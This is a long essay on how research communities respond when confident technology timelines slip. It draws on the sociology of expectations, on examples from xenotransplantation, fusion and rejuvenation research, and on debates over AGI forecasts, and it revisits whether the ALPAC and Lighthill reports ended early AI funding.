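# How research communities respond when confident technology timelines slip

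## How forecasts become commitments, and what counts as a slip

Some research fields, such as fusion power, nanotechnology and fuel cells, exist to build a technology that does not yet work, or does not yet work well enough to sell. Artificial intelligence began as one of these fields. People in them win money, recruits and attention partly by saying when the technology will arrive, and often the date passes without it. Sociologists and historians of science study what happens to the field after that. The question also matters to organisations that work on the safety of advanced AI, which have their own timelines to worry about.

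In the early 1990s, new methods of gene transfer raised hopes of making pig tissue acceptable to the human immune system, and xenotransplantation (the use of animal tissues and organs in human transplant surgery) suddenly looked close. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) reports that one of the main British companies in the field expected to be running clinical trials in 1996. The trials did not happen. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) recounts that animal studies went poorly and that the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, a British xenotransplantation firm, almost overnight. People lost their funding, but whether the technology could work remained an open question. Surgeons first put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022.

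### Why people promise before they have a product

Researchers in a field with no product to show buyers have to ask people to believe in it first. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, gives a promise two main ingredients. One is a problem that many people already think is urgent, such as the shortage of donor organs. Studies of fuel cells call a broad problem or goal like this a "frame". The other is credibility, which depends on what the promisers have done before and who supports them. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, point out that these demands conflict. Promoters justify a new technology by stressing how radically it differs from everything available, but credibility comes from experience, which nobody has with something radically new.

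A date eases the difficulty a little by giving a funder something to schedule. It also supplies a reason to hurry, and Joly finds that such promises regularly include the claim that latecomers will find no place left. Competition then leads people to make bigger claims. Brown argues that the loudest voices spread their expectations furthest, and that early promises will therefore "almost necessarily" exaggerate.

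That may be too strong. In *Sociology of low expectations*, Gardner, Samuel and Williams studied a clinical team providing deep brain stimulation to children and young people, and found that modest, uncertain visions of the future could also give a project momentum. The team was already treating patients, though, and it is probably easier to be modest when you have something to show. Promising isn't bad in itself either, since it lets people trust one another enough to cooperate on work whose outcome nobody knows, as Gaillard notes in *The rise and fall of promises*.

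### The promise-requirement cycle

The sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how a statement about the future acquires force. Their name for the process is the promise-requirement cycle, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Someone makes a promise, usually a vague one, about what a technology could do.
2. A funder accepts it. The promise now justifies a budget and a "protected space" in which researchers can work before they have results.
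3. The funder and the researchers translate the vague promise into a programme, with particular functions to achieve and milestones to reach.
4. The researchers must now deliver what had been only a possibility. Their results feed the next promise, and the cycle starts again.

The gap between the promise and the actual work may shrink with each turn, but Borup and Konrad (2004) warn in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* that it does not always shrink.

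Hybrid maize in post-war France, one of Joly and Le Renard's cases, fits the scheme well. French experts returned from visits to the United States convinced that hybrid seed would modernise a backward farm sector. The government's plan then set targets for increasing the maize area from 300,000 to 372,000 hectares and yields from 1.5 to 2 tonnes per hectare between 1948 and 1952. Marshall Plan money paid for American seed. Specific organisations also took responsibility for acting on the general belief in hybrids. The growers' association organised seed production in France, and the national agronomic institute took on breeding high-yielding varieties for French soils and climate, which it had ready by the late 1950s.

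A forecast can also become a commitment by determining who sits on a committee. A British regulator told Brown and Michael that the committee overseeing xenotransplantation had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because at the time everyone thought the field was about whole organs. Transplanting animal cells into the brain was also a possibility.

When a researcher first predicts a date, it is an opinion, and an error does little harm. Once a ministry has budgeted around that date and a student has chosen a thesis because of it, the same error upsets plans made in good faith. The people who made them may well feel that someone broke a promise, even if the researcher only meant to guess.

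### Expectations that people share without believing them

The sociology of expectations is the study of how forecasts about technology affect what people do now, regardless of their accuracy. It took shape around 2000, and a group of European scholars founded the Expectations Network in 2002. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) became one of the standard references. The field's central concept is the collective expectation, a belief about a technology's future that people in a field can treat as shared and must take into account, whether or not they hold it. A surgeon who doubts that pig kidneys will work still has to reckon with a drug company, a regulator and a patients' association that are acting as if they will.

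A single person can have private doubts and still express confidence in public. Brown and Michael borrow the idea of a "certainty trough" from Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. The people who produce knowledge are unsure of it because they know how the experiments went. Opponents and competitors are also unsure of it. Users, who know the results but not the difficulties behind them, have the fewest doubts. When a scientist is raising money, she acts as a user of her own research and speaks with a user's confidence.

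Around 2000, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons and officials, and ran discussion groups with members of the public, to learn how people remember old promises and use those memories. Their interviewees largely agreed that hopes for pig organs had been naive, but they disagreed about the next candidate, stem cells. A kidney surgeon thought stem cells would meet fewer obstacles, since putting a pig kidney into a person meant "going against basic biology". A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, where much of the excitement about cloning began, expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles, arguing that scientists seeking money are always under pressure to hype.

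The surgeon blamed the technology, while the researcher blamed the way people sell technologies, and only the researcher's explanation also applies to the next promise. Brown and Michael suggest that those closest to laboratory work are more likely to generalise in this way, but they call their evidence a "small fieldwork snapshot", and both men's views also suited the research they wanted to see supported or resisted. A firmer observation is that people choose what lesson to draw from a missed date, and their choice shapes which promise they believe next.

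### Four events that people call a slip

A forecast slips when its publicly stated date passes without the predicted technology arriving, or when that date is publicly moved later. In practice, people use the word "slip" for four different events, which reflect on the forecaster in different ways.

The simplest slip is a missed point prediction. The company predicted a trial in 1996, and the year ended without one. How badly this reflects on the company depends on how sure it claimed to be, and point predictions usually leave that out.

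A forecaster can also slip by announcing a later median, the date by which they give the technology a 50% chance of arriving. Someone who said 2032 last year and says 2035 today has slipped, even though both years are still ahead. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is one example, since its forecasters have publicly revised their dates in this way. Such a revision may be a retreat or an honest response to new evidence.

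A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met, for example that fusion power will arrive in twenty years if governments pay for the reactors. If the money never comes, the forecast has not been tested. Some fusion researchers defend their field this way against the joke that its power plants are always 30 years away. This defence is credible only if the forecaster recorded the condition beforehand, since anyone can find an unmet condition afterwards. Audiences also tend to forget conditions. Brown describes a 2003 British government paper that committed £10 million to gene therapy over three years and suggested that clinical licences might follow within five to ten years. A patient would probably remember the five to ten years.

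Finally, someone may change the definition so that the date no longer applies. Surgeons had used pig heart valves for years before the excitement about xenotransplantation in the 1990s, so the technology had arrived before anyone promised it if valves count, but not if the word means a working pig kidney. Forecasters also define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work, in different ways, so someone can postpone its arrival with a stricter definition or declare it early with a looser one.

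### Why a moving date need not mean a bad forecast

Besides the median, a forecast has a modal date, the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. The two can be far apart, and it is a mistake to read either as a deadline.

Suppose a technology has the same chance of arriving every year, about 2.3%. The chance that it has not arrived after 30 years is about one half (0.977^30), so the median wait is 30 years. If 30 years pass without it, the yearly chance is still 2.3% and the median wait is still 30 years. A forecaster who knew these odds would have predicted 1996 in 1966, 2026 in 1996, and 2056 in 2026. There is a one-in-four chance that the technology would not arrive in those 60 years, so a forecaster who made no mistakes could still look incompetent or dishonest to anyone keeping a list of the dates.

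The modal date, the single most likely year of arrival, is always the coming year, because the technology can arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived before then. Our perfect forecaster would correctly answer "this year" if asked every January for the most likely year, and about 98% of the time the year would end without an arrival.

Real forecasters do not know the yearly chance, and their uncertainty makes the date recede faster. Suppose a forecaster thinks the median wait is equally likely to be 10 years or 30. Her overall median is then about 16 and a half years away. The chance of 30 years passing without arrival is one in eight if the median wait is 10 years, and one in two if it is 30. If that happens, she should put 80% on the slower hypothesis, which moves her median to about 24 years away. The technology is then further off than when she began, even though she has updated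 her forecast correctly.

This defence assumes a constant yearly chance of success, which is reasonable for a technology that depends on a lucky discovery. It fits poorly when people claim to be building the technology step by step, because each completed step should bring the end nearer. Anyone who reports steady progress for 30 years and still forecasts another 30 needs to explain why the remaining time has not shrunk.

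Scoring many forecasts together is still one way to check a forecaster. If someone gives median dates for 20 unrelated technologies, about ten should arrive on time. If the medians are sound, the chance that two or fewer do is about one in 5,000, so that result would be much stronger evidence against the forecaster than one long delay. The forecasts must be unrelated because 20 predictions that depend on the same budget can all fail for one reason.

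The other check is to look at intermediate milestones. Researchers on pig organs believed that once they overcame hyperacute rejection, the first violent immune response, pig grafts would behave much like human ones. One commercial researcher told Brown and Michael that they did not, because further immune barriers lay behind the first. An observer could learn more from this failed prediction about how the technology worked than from dates alone.

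Both checks assume that the date was an honest estimate. If someone picked it to win a grant, it was never a median estimate, and missing it is mostly evidence about how people win grants.

### Promises of benefit and warnings of harm

The forecasts discussed so far come from people who want the technology to arrive, but others name a date because they fear it. A dated warning predicts harm and states or implies a time by which it will come. Borup and Konrad treat such negative expectations as part of the same exchange of ideas about the future, though they think positive ones dominate in most fields. Positive and negative expectations also reinforce each other. Brown calls risk and opportunity "flip sides", since a technology powerful enough to cure everything also sounds powerful enough to do great damage.

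For the company that promised pig organs, the delay was simply a loss. For someone warning of a dangerous technology, a delay helps by leaving more time to prepare, but it may also damage their credibility, because outsiders remember the predicted date.

A warning that people heed can prevent the harm it describes, and the date then passes just as it would have if the danger had never existed. Promises mostly lack this complication, and can even help to fulfil themselves by drawing in money and talent. Most warnings are conditional forecasts (this will happen *unless* we act), and listeners drop the "unless" as readily as they drop the "if" from a promise.

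AI safety organisations are in this position. They are the government institutes, nonprofits, university groups, advocacy groups and company teams that work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many of them take no position on when such AI will arrive, but their funders and recruits often do, and this affects what the funders will pay for and what the recruits will work on. A donor who expects dangerous systems in three years has little reason to fund a research programme that needs ten. When a donor accepts a dated warning and pays for work to finish before that date, the promise-requirement cycle has begun with a warning instead of a promise, and the people hired take on the same obligations. Company teams face a further difficulty because their employers are promising the technology whose dangers the teams are there to prevent. The same slip can therefore disappoint the investors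 and give the safety team the time it wanted.

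## Four views of what a missed date does to a field

Extra time helps a safety team only if people still fund the team and listen to it after the predicted date has passed. People were arguing about whether this happens long before the current worry about AI, and they hold four main views. Some say that a field that overpromises ruins itself. Sociologists of technology tend to reply that research needs promises and usually survives the ones that fail. Scientists whose dates have passed often say that the dates assumed funding that never came. Many people who warn about advanced AI say that their warning never depended on a date. A person can consistently hold several of these views, and some of the people below do.

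### Overpromising ruins a field

Most funders cannot judge research for themselves, so they rely partly on how confident the researchers sound. When a confidently predicted date passes without the promised result, funders learn to discount that confidence. Because they struggle to tell which researchers were careful, they discount everyone, including those who urged caution. On the bleakest version of this view, a field that loses its funders' trust cannot regain it, because every later promise reminds people of the first. The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave his colleagues a warning of this kind in 1984, a few years before the AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest that began in the late 1980s. Brown and Michael write that failed expectations have in some cases "severely damaged" the credibility of whole professions and institutions.

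Some people in fusion fear the same thing now that private companies are promising power plants soon. In Land and Climate Review's *Nuclear fusion will change the world*, a critic of those companies calls the claim of power within five years "ludicrous" and expects many, if not all, of the firms making such claims to go bankrupt. The critic worries less about the investors than about publicly funded laboratories, which could close if the private firms collapse, leaving researchers without budgets because of dates they did not set.

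Helen Toner, a former board member of the AI company OpenAI, has a similar worry about AI safety. She was one of 20 people the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, his December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review. Toner fears that people who make the most aggressive forecasts of AGI are setting themselves up for a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment", and that people who worry about AI but never said AGI was close will lose credibility too. Outsiders tend to lump together people whom insiders would put in different groups, and the usual nickname, "doomer", covers anyone who thinks AI could be catastrophic.

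In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that much of the damage comes before the date is missed, while people still believe the forecast. He is writing about forecasters who wanted to slow AI down. By announcing that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) would soon transform the world, he thinks, they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity", which was more persuasive because the forecasters seemed independent. The companies grew rich on a promise of AGI that they had not kept. Officials came to believe that national survival depended on the technology, while calmer predictions and warnings about harms that AI was already causing, such as cybercrime and fake pornography, went unheard.

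Marcus's main example is a dispute over military AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human control. Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, then turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth pressed so hard partly because of the hype. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the forecasters went wrong by assuming politicians would respond sensibly to careful argument. Mock says they told politicians that AI was the hinge of history without considering what would happen when politicians tried to seize it.

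Most of the harm Marcus describes would have followed even if the forecast were right, which makes this an unusual charge against a forecast. Free publicity enriches a company whether or not AGI arrives on time. Only the last part of his argument, that people may ignore the warning when "true AGI does arrive", depends on the date being missed. In the summer of 2025 he was attacking timelines of two to three years, so the dates he objected to, 2027 or 2028, are still ahead. His causal claim is also hard to establish, since the companies were advertising themselves energetically and governments had their own reasons to want the technology. Marcus says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" responsible for Hegseth's behaviour.

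### Research needs promises and survives their failure

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who described the promise-requirement cycle, developed their view partly by following engineers who worked on membranes, thin filters that separate liquids and gases. At conferences, van Lente kept hearing questions about what Shell was planning, how far the Californian companies had got and what Japan was funding, although engineers usually describe their job as finding and solving problems. Firms didn't want to be left behind in a field that everyone else seemed to think was promising, and each firm that joined for this reason gave the next another reason to join. One interviewee told van Lente that membrane technology must be worth taking seriously because someone from a university was now describing its history.

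Van Lente concluded that a new technology begins with a promise, which engineers then work to make true. The promise brings in money, helps researchers choose among many possible directions, and lets people who have never met coordinate. A company will not develop a pump for a machine that nobody else intends to build, and a student will not spend five years learning to run that machine. Proving that the technology works takes all of these people, so it would never happen if they all waited for proof first. The complaint that early promises go beyond the evidence therefore overlooks their purpose.

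Even an error may be useful. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that people often begin ambitious projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then prove more ingenious than they expected. He called this the "Hiding Hand". The argument is appealing, but it has an obvious gap because it is based on projects where people found that ingenuity and leaves out those where they underestimated the difficulties and failed.

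Defenders of promises think fields can usually absorb failures because promises are made at several levels. Van Lente, in *Promising technology* (1993), describes how promises turn into requirements at connected levels, from individual projects up to the general belief that technology will progress, and illustrates this with the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. A researcher whose new material fails can still appeal to the promise of the wider field, and if the field disappoints, to progress in general. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), compared three hypes: internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance at higher temperatures than earlier superconductors could). The hypes followed very different patterns, and how well a field coped with disappointment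 depended on how expectations at different levels interacted. This counts equally against the claims that overpromising always ruins a field and that fields always recover.

Recent research on companies describes the recovery in more detail. In *When hype collides with morality* (2025), Hampel and Dalpiaz followed a heavily promoted financial technology company that lost its moral standing with outsiders and later regained it. They attribute both the loss and the repair to how the company described the moral limits on its pursuit of growth, because the description affected how it behaved. Better public relations alone would not have restored its standing. *Confronting the Limits of Symbolic Actions* examines entrepreneurs whose products fell short of their presentations. Only those who revised buyers' expectations could get the buyers to help work out how to make the product fit. These buyers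 also shared the cost, despite the entrepreneurs' earlier claims.

A space company tried a different way to restore its credibility after a catastrophic failure, according to a research summary by Esbri, a Swedish organisation that publicises research on entrepreneurship. It broadened its purpose to giving more people access to space and learning through tests, a promise that is harder to break. However, the researchers warn that a safer design may be able to do less than the original, so making grander claims about it creates a new credibility problem.

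All of this makes repair look like ordinary work. Pollock and Williams, two Edinburgh researchers who study the business of hype, suggest that hype has become part of the digital economy's infrastructure, and many people now earn their living by managing it. The consulting firm Gartner publishes charts that show every new technology passing through a "trough of disillusionment" on its way to usefulness. Joly observes that such a chart makes disappointment look natural. It may also help a struggling field, whose members can tell investors that the trough is to be expected.

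However, the evidence on repair comes mostly from individual companies. A company can change its story faster than a research field can, because a field has no one in charge who can revise everybody's expectations at once. The entrepreneurs who won their buyers' help also had a product to sell, even if it worked badly, whereas fusion developers have no reactor for buyers to help install.

### The dates assumed money that never came

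Scientists who have lived through a missed date often blame a lack of funding. They say their forecast assumed a properly funded programme, but the funders paid for something much smaller. They think a funder who accepts a promise takes on an obligation too.

Fusion researchers are the ones who most often argue that dates slip because funding falls short. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (May 2026), Carlos Romero Talamás, founder of the fusion company Terra Fusion, says that optimism about near dates implied "adequate and sustained funding", and that until recently "it was never enough". Funding also depended more on politics than on results. During the lean periods many of his colleagues moved to other subjects, and many did not return when funding recovered, so the field lost practical experience that money could not quickly replace. Tammy Ma, director of a fusion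 institute at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, says more generally that progress will come in proportion to resources.

Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, says in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that for much of its history fusion received "sub-critical" funding, enough to keep the programme alive but not to solve all the necessary problems. He thinks budgets roughly followed the price of oil, rising after the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsing when prices fell in the late 1980s. If he is right, funding depended on how badly funders wanted new energy, and the missed dates had little to do with the cuts.

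The argument is also made outside fusion. Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who wants to reverse ageing by repairing the damage that builds up in the body, has made it for two decades. In a 2005 conference paper, *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006), he wrote that treatments might work in laboratory mice in as little as a decade, "subject to adequate funding", and that translating them to humans might take only a couple of decades more. In an interview on Fight Aging!, *We should not regard aging as a fact of life*, he recalls saying in 2004 that there was an even chance of having the therapies in about 25 years, and at least a 10% chance of waiting another hundred. Over the next ten years the field made about three years' worth of progress, which he blames on lack of money.

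In Fight Aging!'s 2018 interview *Aubrey de Grey on Progress and Timescales in Rejuvenation Research*, de Grey gave an even chance of success in humans within 20 years. His median date had moved from about 2029 to about 2038, a slip of nine years in fourteen. He also said the work could go about three times faster with $50 million a year instead of $5 million. These figures fit together fairly well. At a third of the fully funded pace, fourteen years would bring a little under five years of progress, leaving about 20 of the original 25, which matches his 2018 forecast if that forecast also assumed full funding. But de Grey supplied every number, including the measure of progress, so the fit shows only that his account is consistent.

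De Grey's figures also give a funder some reason to hesitate. If ten times the money buys three times the speed, each step forward costs more than three times as much. He could reply that ageing kills so many people that the speed is worth the money. But the funder is then choosing between a slow, cheap programme and a fast, expensive one, and choosing the slow one does not obviously break a promise.

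De Grey did state his condition at the time, which many forecasters don't do, but "adequate funding" is too vague for anyone to tell whether funders met it. A 1976 US government plan for fusion was more precise, giving different dates for different budgets. Romero Talamás says that near dates *implied* funding, a condition that funders may never have heard. All of these people run, or have run, organisations that need money, so each had a reason to blame missed dates on a lack of it.

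The funders and the scientists could both be right. De Grey says money is hardest to get early, when people are not yet convinced the research will succeed. Doubt keeps budgets small, small budgets delay results, and the delay confirms the doubt. In a field caught in this loop, people who blame overpromising and people who blame the budget are describing the same events from different starting points.

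### A warning does not depend on its date

By late 2025, many people who worried about AI had moved their AGI forecasts somewhat later, though forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August to some disappointment, and two White House officials had said the warnings of near AGI were wrong. The people Lovely interviewed were mostly unshaken. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

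Russell compares AI to an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one due to hit the Earth in 2067, nobody would propose waiting until 2066 to start thinking about it. When to start depends on how long the danger will take to arrive compared with how long people need to prepare, and nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control machines more intelligent than we are.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher in Montreal, makes a similar argument about politics. He expects countries may need decades to agree on how to govern dangerous AI, so the work is already urgent even if such AI is decades away. Toner told Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it. She also pointed out that the recent slips are small compared with an earlier change in the other direction. Most researchers long expected AGI to be many decades away,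 and most now put it between a few years and 20 years away.

On this view, a missed date is no reason to relax. If a technology again has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, and preparing for it takes 20 years, people who start now face a 37% chance that it arrives before they are ready. Waiting ten years to start raises that chance to 50%. But if ten years pass without an arrival, people who start then face the same 37% chance from that point.

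A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance of arrival should lower her estimate a little after a missed date. The one described earlier, who thought the median wait equally likely to be 10 years or 30, would at first put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 56%. After 30 years without an arrival, she would put the chance for the next 20 years at 45%. It would be strange, though, to have an urgent programme at 56% and none at 45%.

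Russell's asteroid comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because astronomers can calculate an orbit and nobody would doubt that the asteroid exists. Many people doubt that AI will ever be dangerous in this way, and the comparison gives them no reason to think it will, only a reason to prepare if it will. Missed dates can add to that doubt. If someone predicts AGI by 2027 based on a theory about how language models improve, and it does not arrive, the failure is evidence against the theory as well as the date. It is much weaker evidence against fears of advanced AI that rest on other grounds. But a missed date cannot disprove a warning that has no date, so people who rely on such a warning should be able to name something else that would change their minds.

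The argument also doesn't settle how audiences will behave. Toner accepts that the danger is urgent even if it is 30 years away, but still expects people to lose credibility over false alarms. Even Marcus, who wants the near forecasts to stop, supports work on safety and writes that 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". He agrees with Russell about the need to prepare, but worries more about what happens to that preparation when its best-known advocates name a year.

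### Where the views part

Each view makes claims that the history of other fields can help to check. They disagree most clearly on six points.

1. *Whether slips caused funding cuts.* Those who blame overpromising think that missed dates led funders to withdraw. Paz-Soldan's account of fusion implies that budgets would have fallen with the price of oil whatever researchers had said. A cut soon after a failed promise is weak evidence by itself, because funders may have been cutting other fields at the same time.

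2. *Whether resources explain the delay.* If they do, progress should have sped up when money arrived and slowed when it went. If researchers underestimated the problem, well-funded programmes should have missed their dates too. Both can be true of one field, and the proportion matters to anyone deciding whether to give it more.

3. *What lets a field or an organisation survive.* Van Lente's answer is that broad expectations can outlast a particular failure. The studies of companies suggest that promisers also have to change what they claim, and sometimes how they behave. A field may survive while its organisations do not: research on pig organs continued after Novartis withdrew its money from Imutran.

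4. *Whether false alarms lose audiences.* Toner and Marcus expect that they do. Russell's and Krueger's argument can be entirely sound and still fail to persuade anyone, if listeners judge a danger by whether the last predicted date came true. It is also unclear whether they would blame the forecaster alone or everyone who gave a similar warning.

5. *Who leaves.* Romero Talamás says that fusion lost people when the money ran out. If disillusionment matters more, people should leave after a missed date even where jobs remain, and those who joined because of the date should go first. A field that loses its newest enthusiasts is in a different position from one that loses the people who know how to run the machines.

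6. *What to plan for.* Someone who fears the loss of trust will avoid naming near dates, while someone who thinks promises are necessary will keep making them and prepare to revise them. Researchers who blame funders have reason to attach a price to every forecast. For Krueger the main risk is starting too late, so he would begin slow work such as international agreements now, even at the cost of some effort on dangers that turn out to be far away.

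## Did broken promises end the funding of early AI?

People who think overpromising ruins a field often point to AI. In the usual story, the founders promised thinking machines, the machines did not appear, and governments stopped paying, first in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s.

Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, made one of the boldest promises. He wrote in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to do any job that people did in organisations. He also expected them to match the brain's ability to solve problems within ten years. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes both forecasts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, but he thinks AI had only one winter, beginning in the late 1980s, and not the two usually described.

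Simon was wrong on both counts, but his dates don't fit well with the idea that broken promises ended the funding. The reviews that supposedly ended AI's first boom appeared in 1966 and 1973, more than a decade before his 25 years were up. Simon suffered little for his mistake. In 1975 he and his colleague Allen Newell won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

AI's main funder had not held anyone to a deadline either. Haigh writes that during the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) reportedly outspent all the world's other funders of AI combined. Most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without formal competition or a commitment to particular results. ARPA mostly skipped the step in the promise-requirement cycle that turns promises into milestones, so AI researchers could make wrong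 predictions without failing to do what they were paid for.

### The review of machine translation

Machine translation had a more definite purpose, which was to let the American government read Russian science. By the mid-1960s the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded research on it for about ten years. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy set up a committee, known as ALPAC, which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned.

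*Language and Machines*, the committee's 1966 National Academy of Sciences report, concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was likely to do so soon. In one test, readers of raw machine translations of Russian physics took 21% longer than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". A demonstration ten years earlier had produced more readable English, but only because its designers had chosen the sentences to be translated.

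The Air Force's machine translations, once corrected by human editors, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. There was also no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 registered as looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee wrote that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need.

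All of this would have counted against the programme even if nobody had promised anything. A funder comparing prices had good reason to choose the human translators.

The committee still recommended that the government support the study of language by computer as a science, without expecting practical translations from it. Some people at the Academy feared that readers would miss this recommendation, and Pierce added a statement suggesting $2.5 million to $3 million a year for such research. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation, about $20 million over ten years.

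John Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996), a history of the ALPAC report and its effects, that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years, and that for a long time an interest in the subject was "something to keep quiet about". *Communications of the ACM* reported at the time that the findings had disturbed many research administrators and that the bad publicity had left the technology's future uncertain. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation.

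However, some of these projects had ended before the committee reported. Hutchins lists those at the universities of Washington and Michigan, which ended in 1962, and at Harvard, which ended in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no money since 1963. Two other projects continued for years after the report, one until 1972 and the other until 1975.

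The committee also published what each agency had spent, a rare series of figures for the period. Air Force spending on machine translation fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, two years before the committee first met. It then rose to just over $2 million in 1964 and fell to $680,000 in 1965. These figures are a rough guide at best, because Hutchins thinks up to two-thirds of the Air Force money may have gone on computer equipment. Still, they suggest that support was unsteady before the report appeared. The report probably completed a withdrawal that some funders had already begun, and made it much harder for anyone to resume funding.

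### The Lighthill report

Seven years later, a critical review of AI itself appeared in Britain. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy them an American computer. Brian Flowers, the council's head, wanted help deciding which requests to support, according to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* by McCarthy, one of the field's founders. Flowers turned to James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had never worked on AI. Lighthill spent 39 days on the review and charged £491.40.

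The council published Lighthill's survey with comments from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill saw value in using computers to automate particular jobs, such as reading printed characters, and to model the brain and mind. He doubted the value of work meant to join the two into a single science. He called this work "building robots", and included in it any program that imitated a human ability, such as conversation or solving puzzles, without doing a useful job.

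Missed promises were part of his case. He wrote that people had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes, and that no part of it had since produced the "major impact that was then promised". He considered whether it would be fairer to judge the robot builders by their achievements than by their past expectations, but decided that some comparison with the old forecasts was justified because people were still making wild ones. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. If researchers had stopped making such promises, his review might have been gentler.

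Lighthill also had technical objections. Researchers had hoped to find methods of reasoning that would work on any subject, but their programs succeeded only with a great deal of built-in knowledge about one subject. He blamed the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, a plan of ten steps has ten billion versions, and a computer that is ten times faster can look only one step further ahead. Meanwhile, engineers were doing well without AI. A British company had used conventional control methods to build an automatic system that landed large aircraft better than human pilots did.

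The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers for Agar (2020), *What is science for?*, and found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. But Agar traces the criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a paper on the noise made by moving air for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers.

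Haigh goes further, saying the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one but leaves open how much it influenced Lighthill. A steer is weaker evidence than Haigh's wording suggests, since a council can hint at the answer it expects without having decided to close a laboratory. But Michie certainly had local enemies. Agar cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that other departments, burdened with teaching, resented the AI researchers' publicity and freedom to do research. Michie himself had drawn a map of the field for the council in the mid-1960s, with two established areas and a doubtful bridge between them, and Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his own map on it.

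Lighthill's report did more damage than its contents seem to justify. An introduction to the archived text describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade, although research continued. Martin Lam, a former civil servant, offers an explanation in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990). He had sat on a government research board and, during the same period, on a jury. On both, he found sensible people who had no idea what to think and were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion. Lam says most people who had heard of the report had not read it and knew only that it was against AI.

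Lighthill had recommended much of the research that came under suspicion. This is the kind of harm that people who worry about overpromising expect it to do to researchers who took no part in it. But Lighthill had no regrets about Edinburgh. In 1982 he wrote that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI there to flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

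Haigh doubts the usual story that Lighthill's report also frightened American funders, because it attacked only one controversial British laboratory. He points out that Congress was already restricting military research at universities. He dates the law to 1973, but Congress passed the best-known restriction, the Mansfield Amendment, in late 1969. It barred the Defense Department from paying for research that had no clear relation to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later.

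The earlier date partly supports Haigh's argument. Congress passed the law in 1969, before Lighthill wrote his report, so it cannot have been reacting to the report. Its members were worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War. But the law cannot by itself explain why money became scarce in 1974. ARPA's managers probably had some choice about how strictly to apply it, and when.

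Haigh's main evidence that AI kept growing is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the supposedly worst years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The field's international conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and researchers founded an independent American association for AI in 1979.

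People clearly did not abandon AI, but joining a society is much easier than getting a grant. Computer science as a whole was also growing quickly. In a later *Communications of the ACM* column, "How the AI Boom Went Bust", Haigh reports that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81, an increase of about 20% a year. SIGART grew by about 21% a year between 1969 and 1978, so AI may have done little more than keep its share of computer science.

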